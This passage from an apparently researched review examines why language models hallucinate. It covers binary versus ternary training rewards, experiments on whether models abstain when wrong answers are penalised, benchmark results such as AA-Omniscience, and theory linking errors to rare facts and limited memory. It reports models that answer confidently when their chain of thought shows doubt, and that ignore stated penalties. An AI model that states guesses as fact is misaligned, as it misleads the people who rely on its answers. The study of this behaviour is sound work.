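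So in at least one real pipeline, earlier post-training mostly taught abstention, and the stage with binary rewards reversed some of that. This supports the grading-incentive account, although the last stage also introduced new training questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models and found that the probability of the first word in a reply became more concentrated at every stage, including the two before binary rewards. If this makes wrong answers sound more confident, as the paper argues, binary reward is only the last of several contributors.

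### Training on mathematics

Developers of reasoning models mostly apply binary rewards to mathematics and code rather than to factual questions. Shi and colleagues trained four models this way, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. Every problem came with the instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The model already answered 70% of these problems before training, so binary reward worsened an existing fault, as it did in the experiments on factual questions.

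Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made by deleting a key condition or introducing a contradiction. Only "I don't know" earned a point on these problems, while the reward on the answerable ones stayed binary. Abstention on the unanswerable word problems rose from 8% to 85% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 0% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed at 10%, and learned to abstain only when unanswerable problems made up 30% or more of its training problems.

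This result narrows the grading-incentive account. A binary reward on answerable questions did not eliminate abstention if the training set also contained questions on which abstaining was correct. The harm came from combining a binary reward with a training set in which every question had an answer. The optimality proof of Kalai and colleagues is consistent with this result because it assumes that every abstention scores zero.

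The mixture reduced accuracy somewhat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, and the largest drop on any mathematics test was 10 points. The mixture's effect on factual questions is harder to judge. On SelfAware, a set of questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, the same model's abstention rate rose from 9% to 99%. But Shi and colleagues didn't test answerable factual questions, so they can't rule out that the model had begun to reply "I don't know" to nearly everything outside mathematics. Recognising that a problem lacks a condition is also a different skill from recognising that one doesn't remember a birthday, because the model can detect a missing condition by reading the problem but has to assess its own memory for the birthday.

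### Comparing finished reasoning models with ordinary ones

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, where they were more accurate. In many cases, the chain of thought expressed uncertainty but the final answer did not. When the researchers let one of the models, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed flat or fell, depending on the dataset.

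The 24% drop is weaker evidence against binary rewards than it first appears. Both models, s1.1 and a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, were trained by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, with no reinforcement learning at this stage. They may have picked up a habit of answering that binary rewards had given their teacher models, or they may have learned it from examples that nearly always end in an answer. The drop is consistent with both explanations. A system prompt that encouraged abstention raised it in both reasoning and ordinary models, so the models could still abstain to some extent when asked.

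Yao and colleagues also tested five models trained only on another model's reasoning. Each model's average accuracy on two factual benchmarks fell, by 0.4 to 9.6 points, whereas accuracy rose in the models trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The worst case was MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, one of three models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA dropped from 45.4% to 15.5%.

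Suppressed abstention cannot explain this drop in accuracy, because replacing "I don't know" with a guess can raise accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. These models got questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly, so their training must have damaged them in some other way. Part of the damage was that they sometimes repeated themselves until they ran out of space, and these replies counted as wrong although they contained no answer. On SimpleQA, such repetition appeared in 17.8% of the wrong replies from DeepMath-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, compared with 5.6% for a model with both kinds of training. In another 4.6% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong replies, the final answer contradicted the reasoning before it.

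Yao and colleagues also blame poorer calibration. They report that, among the models they checked, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened in those with only one kind of training and narrowed in one that had both. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct, and concluded that using only one kind of training destroys this information. However, nine of the ten accuracies in their table of probe results are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA, which suggests a copying error, so the probe results need checking.

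Their comparison has other weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge. The models came from different companies and differed in training data, length of training and much else. For Qwen3-32B, they compared a single model with its reasoning switched on and off, which tests the effect of the chain of thought and not of the training. The claim that full pipelines reduce hallucination is also disputed. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and Ng that found reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after supervised fine-tuning.

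### How far the controlled results carry over

The experiments that change only the reward give the clearest causal evidence, but their models are borderline cases of reasoning models. The models trained by Wei and colleagues wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the training reinforced whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. But they started as ordinary chat models, were then trained only on factual questions, and could write at most 2,048 tokens during training. Developers train their reasoning models for much longer, mainly on problems that reward long derivations. Such training may suppress abstention more, because it involves many more updates, or less, because the problems are so different from factual questions. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that, in small models, the habit of answering instead of abstaining does carry over from mathematics to facts.

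Replications on larger or newer models have so far tested ternary reward but not binary reward. Wei and colleagues applied ternary reward to Qwen2.5-32B, whose wrong answers on CRAG fell from 27.1% to 18.2%, and to Llama-3.3-70B, whose wrong answers over the four benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 21.0% with no loss of accuracy. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used ternary reward on Qwen3-8B, a model from a reasoning family, with a single training run. These results show that ternary reward works in larger or newer models, though with smaller gains in the larger ones, but they don't show how much harm binary reward does in those models.

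Wei and colleagues also ran o3 and GPT-5 on the four benchmarks. Their figures imply that o3 abstained on 0.6% of the questions and answered 32.7% wrongly, while GPT-5 abstained on 6.6% and answered 28.3% wrongly. In the small models, both binary reward and supervised fine-tuning on answers produced abstention rates near zero. OpenAI has not published the rewards or the examples it used to train o3, so either could explain o3's low abstention rate.

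## Do released models guess less when wrong answers cost points?

Developers rarely publish the rewards they use, so outsiders cannot retrain o3 or GPT-5 with a different one, but they can change the prompt. If a model guesses because guessing usually scores well, telling it that wrong answers lose points should make it guess less. Kalai and colleagues tried such a prompt on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, along with one that tells the model never to abstain.

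### Two models with nearly the same knowledge

Telling models to guess helps to explain why o4-mini gives so many more wrong answers than GPT-5-mini.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

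When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered another 61.7% of the questions, and the share of all questions it got right rose by 5.8 percentage points. About 9% of the extra guesses were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess. So the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

When the models were given only the question, o4-mini's error rate was 56 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's. When both models guessed, the difference shrank to less than 3 points, and GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate. Nearly all of the gap came from o4-mini's greater willingness to answer rather than from a difference in knowledge.

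The comparison doesn't show why the two models differ in their willingness to answer. OpenAI may have changed the reward, the example answers or the human-preference training, and GPT-5-mini may also be better at recognizing what it doesn't know. The abstention rate also depends on the test conditions. In OpenAI's earlier SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini, listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions instead of 63%.

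### Four frontier models told what an error costs

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the reasoning models Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with open rubrics. Each rubric stated a confidence threshold of 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% and gave the same percentage as credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer.

They combined this with a simple technique for reducing hallucination. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the reply becomes "I don't know". The table gives the average score per question when a wrong answer costs one point.

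| Model | Question only | With rubric | With consistency check | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The rubric raised every model's score, so stated incentives have some effect. But GPT-5 still scored only 0.18 with the rubric. It was right on 50% of the questions when told to guess, so it would have scored 0.50 by answering exactly those questions and declining the rest.

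With one exception, the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that the model got fewer than 75% of the questions it answered right. A model that followed the rule and judged its own chances accurately would have answered only when it had at least a 75% chance of being right.

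The consistency check shows that the models could have done better with information they already had. For GPT-5, the check alone improved the score more than the rubric alone did. The published scores imply that the check cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Kalai and colleagues expect this kind of loss in accuracy to deter developers.

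With an open rubric, the technique raised scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, however, the second step had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining when they disagreed. The small accuracy gain there (from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-5) comes from a second attempt at the question, not from abstention.

### Bad estimates or a failure to use them?

If models guessed only because grading rewarded it, stating a penalty for wrong answers should have fixed the problem. A penalty might fail for at least two reasons. The model may overestimate its chance of being right, or it may have a reasonable estimate but fail to compare it with the threshold for answering.

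In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that a right answer or a refusal would score zero and a wrong answer would lose a point. Refusing is then the best choice however confident the model is, but on GPQA's science questions the models refused only 6–42% of the time.

The models could do the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the science questions with a pure gamble on four options, the same models refused 93–99% of the time. They struggled when they had to answer a question and weigh the stakes together. Splitting the task into separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision helped a great deal. With a penalty of 8 on GPQA, it raised GPT-4o's score from −3.21 to −0.05.

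However, some models also made the opposite error, which a habit of guessing can't explain. They refused some questions even when a wrong answer lost no points and a right answer earned one.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points and found that the models abstained about as often, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong. They also asked each model for its confidence and calculated what it would have scored if it had answered only when that confidence exceeded the threshold. The table shows some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are adjusted for penalty size, and a model that always abstains scores zero.

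| Model | Its own decisions | Its stated confidence applied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.78 | −0.46 |

Most of the points GPT-5-mini lost came from answering when its stated confidence was too low to justify an answer. More than half of the points Gemini 2.5 Flash lost came from stated confidence that was too high. The calculation favors stated confidence, though, because a penalty of 10 sets the threshold for answering at 91%. A model whose stated confidence is usually about 67%, GPT-5-mini's average, would avoid most losses by abstaining below that threshold, even if its estimates were rough.

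*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 frontier models on grade-school mathematics, medical exam questions and GPQA, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner responded to the penalties no better than the other models, and some were among the least responsive.

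It isn't clear why the four models tested by Kalai and colleagues responded more. Their prompt stated the confidence threshold directly, whereas a bare penalty leaves the model to work out the threshold. But they found similar performance in a small side test that stated the penalty. The type of question may matter more. A model often has no information to reason from on SimpleQA questions about obscure names or dates, but it can work through a mathematics or science problem and usually reach an answer.

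### Wording matters more than the size of the penalty

Some prompts make models abstain often. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known people and works. The model answered 97% of them by default, but only 29% when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The researchers then made it guess on the questions it had declined, and found that the instruction had held back 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53% of those that would have been right. Llama-3-8B declined almost every question when given the same instruction.

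Changing the stakes had less consistent effects. Zong and colleagues first offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only above 70% confidence. Raising the penalty to 100 points moved that threshold above 99%, but the model abstained on 47% of the questions it would have got wrong, compared with 48% before. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40 points, the share rose to 78%. Even then, the model answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right, although a right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned 40.

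Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the threshold. The main experiment tested 12 versions of small open models, from four families at three stages of post-training. Each version answered factual questions under the rubric of Kalai and colleagues, with or without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate.

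| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at each threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect on abstention with the line and slightly reduced it without the line. A model that declines a question at a low threshold should also decline it at a higher one, but on average the models broke this rule on 13.5% of the questions.

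With the extra line and a 50% threshold, the models also abstained too much, answering only 7% of the questions. Moon then applied the threshold for the models, using their own estimates of whether their answers were correct, adjusted to match how often such answers had been right. With this procedure, 46% of the questions got an answer, and 71% of those answers were right.

Moon also showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where following the threshold exactly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and contained only the numbers, which resembles the gambling result of Wu and colleagues. Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, scored 0.31 and 0.46 when the prompt included the question. But when they had to decide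 about their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

These models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow thresholds better. Moon cites *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which found that large models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose. But they didn't follow the threshold closely. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was only 10%.

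### Can habit explain the failure?

A defender of the grading-incentive account can reply that thousands of training updates made guessing a habit that an instruction can't undo. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret their results this way, and it fits Kalai and colleagues' suggestion that models are always in test-taking mode.

The reply is plausible, but none of these prompting experiments compares models that differ only in whether their training rewarded guessing. The effect of wording also counts against it. If a deeply trained habit of answering made models ignore penalties, one extra line in the prompt shouldn't raise abstention from 20% to 91%. The models in Moon's experiment readily abstained once the prompt offered abstention as one of two permitted replies, but they hardly responded to the size of the penalty.

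Incentives may still explain that. If training questions never state a penalty, training doesn't reward a model for taking one into account, so the model has no incentive to learn how. This is weaker than the original claim because it explains why models lack a skill, not why they tend to guess. It would also apply to models that abstain too much.

Testing the account with prompts is also difficult because either result can seem to confirm it. If a model guesses less under a penalty, that seems to show that incentives matter, and if it guesses as much as before, that seems to show that training left a strong habit of guessing. A prompt test can count against the account only if its defenders say in advance how strong that habit should be.

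### How much do released models differ?

Another approach is to give many companies' models the same test and penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released such a benchmark in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it gives no numerical confidence threshold.

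The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The benchmark also has its own definition of hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

This leaves out the questions the model got right, so it comes closer to measuring how often a model answers when it doesn't know. It can be very different from the share of all questions answered wrongly. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated from the published scores. The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, so they aren't directly comparable with the other rows.

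| Model | Version | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Benchmark's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | about 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | about 31% | about 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | about 22% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |

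Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 both gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, but the hallucination rate is 26% for Haiku and 69% for Fable. Fable 5.1 answered far more questions correctly, which left fewer to get wrong, but it guessed wrong on most of those.

A model can get a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. The main score has a similar weakness. A model that abstained on every question would get zero, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in the 2025 results. Nearly all of those models would have scored better by never answering, even though the prompt told them to abstain unless confident.

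By October 2026, the best models scored well above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but scored higher because it made far fewer errors. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

### What the differences imply about leaderboards

All these companies face the same public leaderboards, so the leaderboards alone can't explain why one model guesses on most of the questions it can't answer and another on very few. The differences must come from something that varies between developers or models, such as the rewards and example answers used in training, how well a model's confidence predicts whether it is right, or how much weight a company gives to each leaderboard.

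A company's position can also change quickly. When AA-Omniscience first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. In version 1.1, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and a high hallucination rate, while Google had the two models with the lowest rates. In the February 2026 experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had abstained on about 1% of SimpleQA questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 had abstained on about 33%. The two tests use different questions and prompts, but a reversal this large suggests developers have considerable control over how often their models guess.

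Accuracy leaderboards may still push every developer towards models that guess, even if some resist more than others. In that case, changing the leaderboards would make every model guess less. Comparing models that are all ranked on the same leaderboards can't measure this shared effect. The comparison does count against the stronger claim that leaderboard competition keeps developers from releasing models that abstain.

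The top score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54 in October 2026, as expected under the account after a prominent benchmark began to penalize errors. But the models could also answer more questions correctly by then, and developers may have reduced guessing for other reasons, such as customer complaints.

Artificial Analysis has since also given abstention some weight in its general ranking, the Intelligence Index. In November 2025, the index combined ten tests but didn't include AA-Omniscience. Machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that version 5.0 gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination on it.

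If both percentages enter the index directly with these weights, one more wrong guess by a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would lower the index about 1.4 times as much as one more right guess would raise it. Guessing would then raise the expected index only when the model's confidence is above about 58%. A developer who selects models by this index therefore has a reason to discourage guesses below that level on these questions, although other tests make up the remaining 85% of the score.

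## How much comes from facts the model never learned?

A model needs to guess only on questions it can't answer, and the number of those depends mostly on pretraining. Kalai and colleagues also trace the origin of hallucination to pretraining, and they explain why a model that imitates true text well still produces false statements.

### Writing true text is harder than recognizing it

Start with a finite set of plausible texts, of which *V* are valid and *E* are false. The training text contains only valid ones, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues then define a classification test. Half of its examples come from the training text, the other half are false texts picked at random, and the task is to label each one valid or false. Any language model can serve as a classifier: it accepts a text if its probability of generating that text is above 1/*E*, and otherwise rejects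 it. They prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *δ* is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the share of the training text that they make up. The proof adds up two kinds of misclassification:

1. Each false text that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/*E*. Such texts therefore add at least twice as much to the rate of false statements as to the misclassification rate.
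2. The valid texts that the classifier rejects make up some share of the training text, and half that share of the test. Apart from *δ*, the model gives the rejected texts as a whole the same total probability as the training text does. But it gives each valid one at most 1/*E*, so all of them together get at most *V*/*E*. The rest of that probability has to go to false texts.

The factor of two makes sense if true and false texts look exactly alike. A classifier can then only guess, so it misclassifies half the examples. If false texts far outnumber true ones, a model will generate almost nothing but false texts, which makes its error rate about twice the classifier's.

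Both corrections are small for birthdays. Each person has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, so *V*/*E* is about half a percentage point. Pretraining keeps *δ* small because, if the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions.

### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues use the training data to derive a minimum error rate, a figure the general bound doesn't give for a particular model. A calibrated base model's rate of false statements is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The exact bound subtracts three corrections: *δ*, 2 divided by the number of wrong answers per question, and a sampling term that is negligible for a large training set.

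Suppose 200 of every 1,000 birthday statements in a very large training set concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. The share of observations that occur only once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. So about 200 of another 1,000 birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training set. A calibrated model gives dates for such people as often as the source does, but it can only guess them. About 199 of the 200 guesses will be wrong, so roughly 20% of the model's birthday statements will be hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate about this low, so the bound is nearly exact.

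The errors in this example are about people missing from the training text. The 200 birthdays that appear only once are just used to estimate how many such people there are, and the model may have memorized all 200 of those birthdays.

The theorem implies little about facts that the training text repeats. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they often invent references to books and articles, even though real references also tend to appear many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model represents such facts poorly, a cause that the count of facts appearing only once does not capture.

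Calibration here means that the model generates text in roughly the same proportions as its source. A model can be calibrated in the usual sense, by reporting its confidence accurately, and still abstain. A model that gives the right date for everyone it knows and replies "I don't know" for everyone else makes no errors. But it abstains on about 20% of the occasions when the source would have given a date, so *δ* is about 20% and the bound drops to roughly zero. The theorem therefore explains why a base model guesses, but it doesn't rule out later training that teaches the model to abstain.

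### Testing the theorem

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025; published in PNAS in February 2026), Miao and Kearns varied the share of one-off facts. They first used bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 statements listing a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, then generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slope is compatible with the theorem because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

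The theorem also implies that making a model less calibrated can reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tested this by fine-tuning four small transformers on invented biographies and repeating some of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about them. In T5-small, when 28% of the facts were one-off, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on prompted questions stayed level, but it would have kept improving without the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

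These results support the pretraining half of the theory in small models with artificial data. The models generated statements freely and weren't trained to abstain, so the experiments don't test why hallucination persists after post-training.

### Limited memory can make false confidence efficient

In the theorem on one-off facts, the model errs because it never saw the answer. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) removes that cause by assuming that the model sees every fact in training and that the data contain no errors. Any claim that is not one of these facts counts as false. The model must give each claim a confidence score, but it has too little memory to store all the facts exactly.

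When errors are measured by logarithmic loss, the best use of the memory is provably to give every fact the same high confidence, a fraction *q* of false claims that same confidence, and the remaining false claims zero. This takes log₂(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact. With 10 bits per fact, one false claim in 1,024 gets the same confidence as a fact, and each further bit halves that fraction. The memory can be pictured as a list that stores a short code for each fact instead of the fact itself. A false claim whose code happens to be on the list will pass as true.

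No confidence threshold can fix such a model, because any threshold that rejects those false claims also rejects every fact. Guo and Li found a similar pattern in tiny transformers trained to recognize 15,145 random strings, where some false strings scored as high as the true ones. A fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model used an amount of information within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum for its error rates.

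The model errs here under an objective that never rewards a lucky guess, which seems to conflict with the grading-incentive account, but the result depends on what the objective penalizes. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the lowest possible rate of accepting false claims when the model recognizes only some of the facts. With 10 bits per fact and every fact recognized, the model must accept at least one false claim in 1,024. If it may miss half of the facts, the minimum drops to about one in four million, because it can use the freed memory to store the rest more precisely. Limited memory thus forces a trade-off between forgetting and false confidence, and the training objective determines the balance. Guo and Li recommend putting more weight on rejecting false claims during training.

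A confidence threshold could catch most of Qwen's errors in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, since training with a ternary reward removed far more wrong answers than right ones. Capacity theory is more useful for explaining the confident errors that remain after such training.

### Stored but out of reach

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the article's text up to that point. It counted the fact as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk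 club.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with reasoning. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited pages. But it could directly recall only 63% of the stored rare facts, and 85% of the stored popular ones.

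Reasoning helped the reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

The 95–98% figure probably overstates how much the models store in general. Developers probably prioritize Wikipedia in pretraining, and a hundred words of context may help a model infer a fact it never memorized. Questions about unlisted birthdays or small companies will involve many more facts that the training text never contained.

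Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (*Thinking to Recall*, 2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models, so the stored knowledge stayed the same. Given up to 100 attempts per question, the models answered more questions correctly at least once with reasoning on, even though most questions required only one fact. For Qwen3-32B on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt nearly doubled in some comparisons.

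Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on that benchmark rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Recalling related facts helped further, but when some of those facts were false, the final answer was also more likely to be false.

The "questions the model cannot answer" term in the bookkeeping formula therefore depends on whether the model reasons first. A model that cannot recall a weakly stored fact when it answers immediately may be able to recall it after a thousand tokens of reasoning.

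### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Post-training can also change what a model recalls. Gekhman and others (2024) found that when a model learns new facts through fine-tuning, it starts to get some questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then testing it on other facts it had known before.

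| Fine-tuning | New facts learned | Other known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | about 93% or more | about 91% |

Self-distillation penalizes the model when its answers move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. It reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

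Kaplan and colleagues attribute most of the damage to interference between similar facts. New facts about invented places with realistic names made the model forget facts about real places, whereas a million new facts about random identifiers did almost no harm. If a general habit of answering were the cause, the damage should have been similar in both cases. However, they count an error as a hallucination only if the model previously answered the question correctly, so their result doesn't rule out such a habit on questions the model could never answer.

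In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed from the fine-tuning examples any claim that the base model, Qwen3-4B, couldn't consistently recall. When the resulting model was asked for biographies of 500 people, evidence supported 56% of its claims, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it declined to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561.

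So the model became more cautious without learning more. The rewriting procedure could also turn an example into a refusal if too little of the answer remained, which may have directly taught the model to abstain. Even so, the experiment connects two of the candidate causes, because training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to guess, and that habit only matters where the model has gaps in its knowledge.

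### Does reasoning training change what the model knows?

Knowledge gaps could explain a rise in hallucination between a base model and its reasoning version only if reasoning training made the gaps larger. Most of the evidence suggests that this training adds or removes few facts.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on factual questions with a binary reward and no chain of thought. They removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions, so any gain had to come from better recall.

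| Model | Natural Questions, before | After | SimpleQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 46.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% | 36.9% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 34.1% | 4.2% | 3.9% |

Before reinforcement learning, the models could usually produce the newly correct answers within 256 attempts. The training made these answers more likely. On SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a right answer beforehand, it barely changed accuracy.

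Those models weren't trained to reason, but studies of reasoning models suggest the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models recalled facts better than their instruction-tuned versions in five model families. Prompting the instruction-tuned models to search their knowledge step by step closed most of the gap, so they must have had much of the knowledge already. Models trained to imitate another model's reasoning often didn't show the same improvement. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) argues that such imitation mainly teaches a model to organize knowledge it already has.

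Average accuracy can hide forgetting if a model loses some facts and recovers others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracts the number expected from lucky guesses. In reasoning models trained from base models, forgetting was generally low, though moderate for knowledge questions and large for questions about culture. Ordinary instruction tuning caused similar amounts, so a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model built on the same base should have forgotten about equally much. But the tests were multiple-choice, and Calderon and colleagues found that models can often recognize an answer they can't produce, so recall may have suffered more than these results indicate.

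Some evidence points to greater damage. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) warns that reasoning training can weaken factual grounding, especially if it runs long without a penalty for drifting from the original model, but the declines it reports are mainly in perception and robustness. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) found that performance on subjects outside the training set fell quickly once the chains of thought began to shorten, and kept falling as training continued. The clearest case is still the collapse of MiMo-7B-RL-Zero on TriviaQA, although endless repetition may account for part of it.

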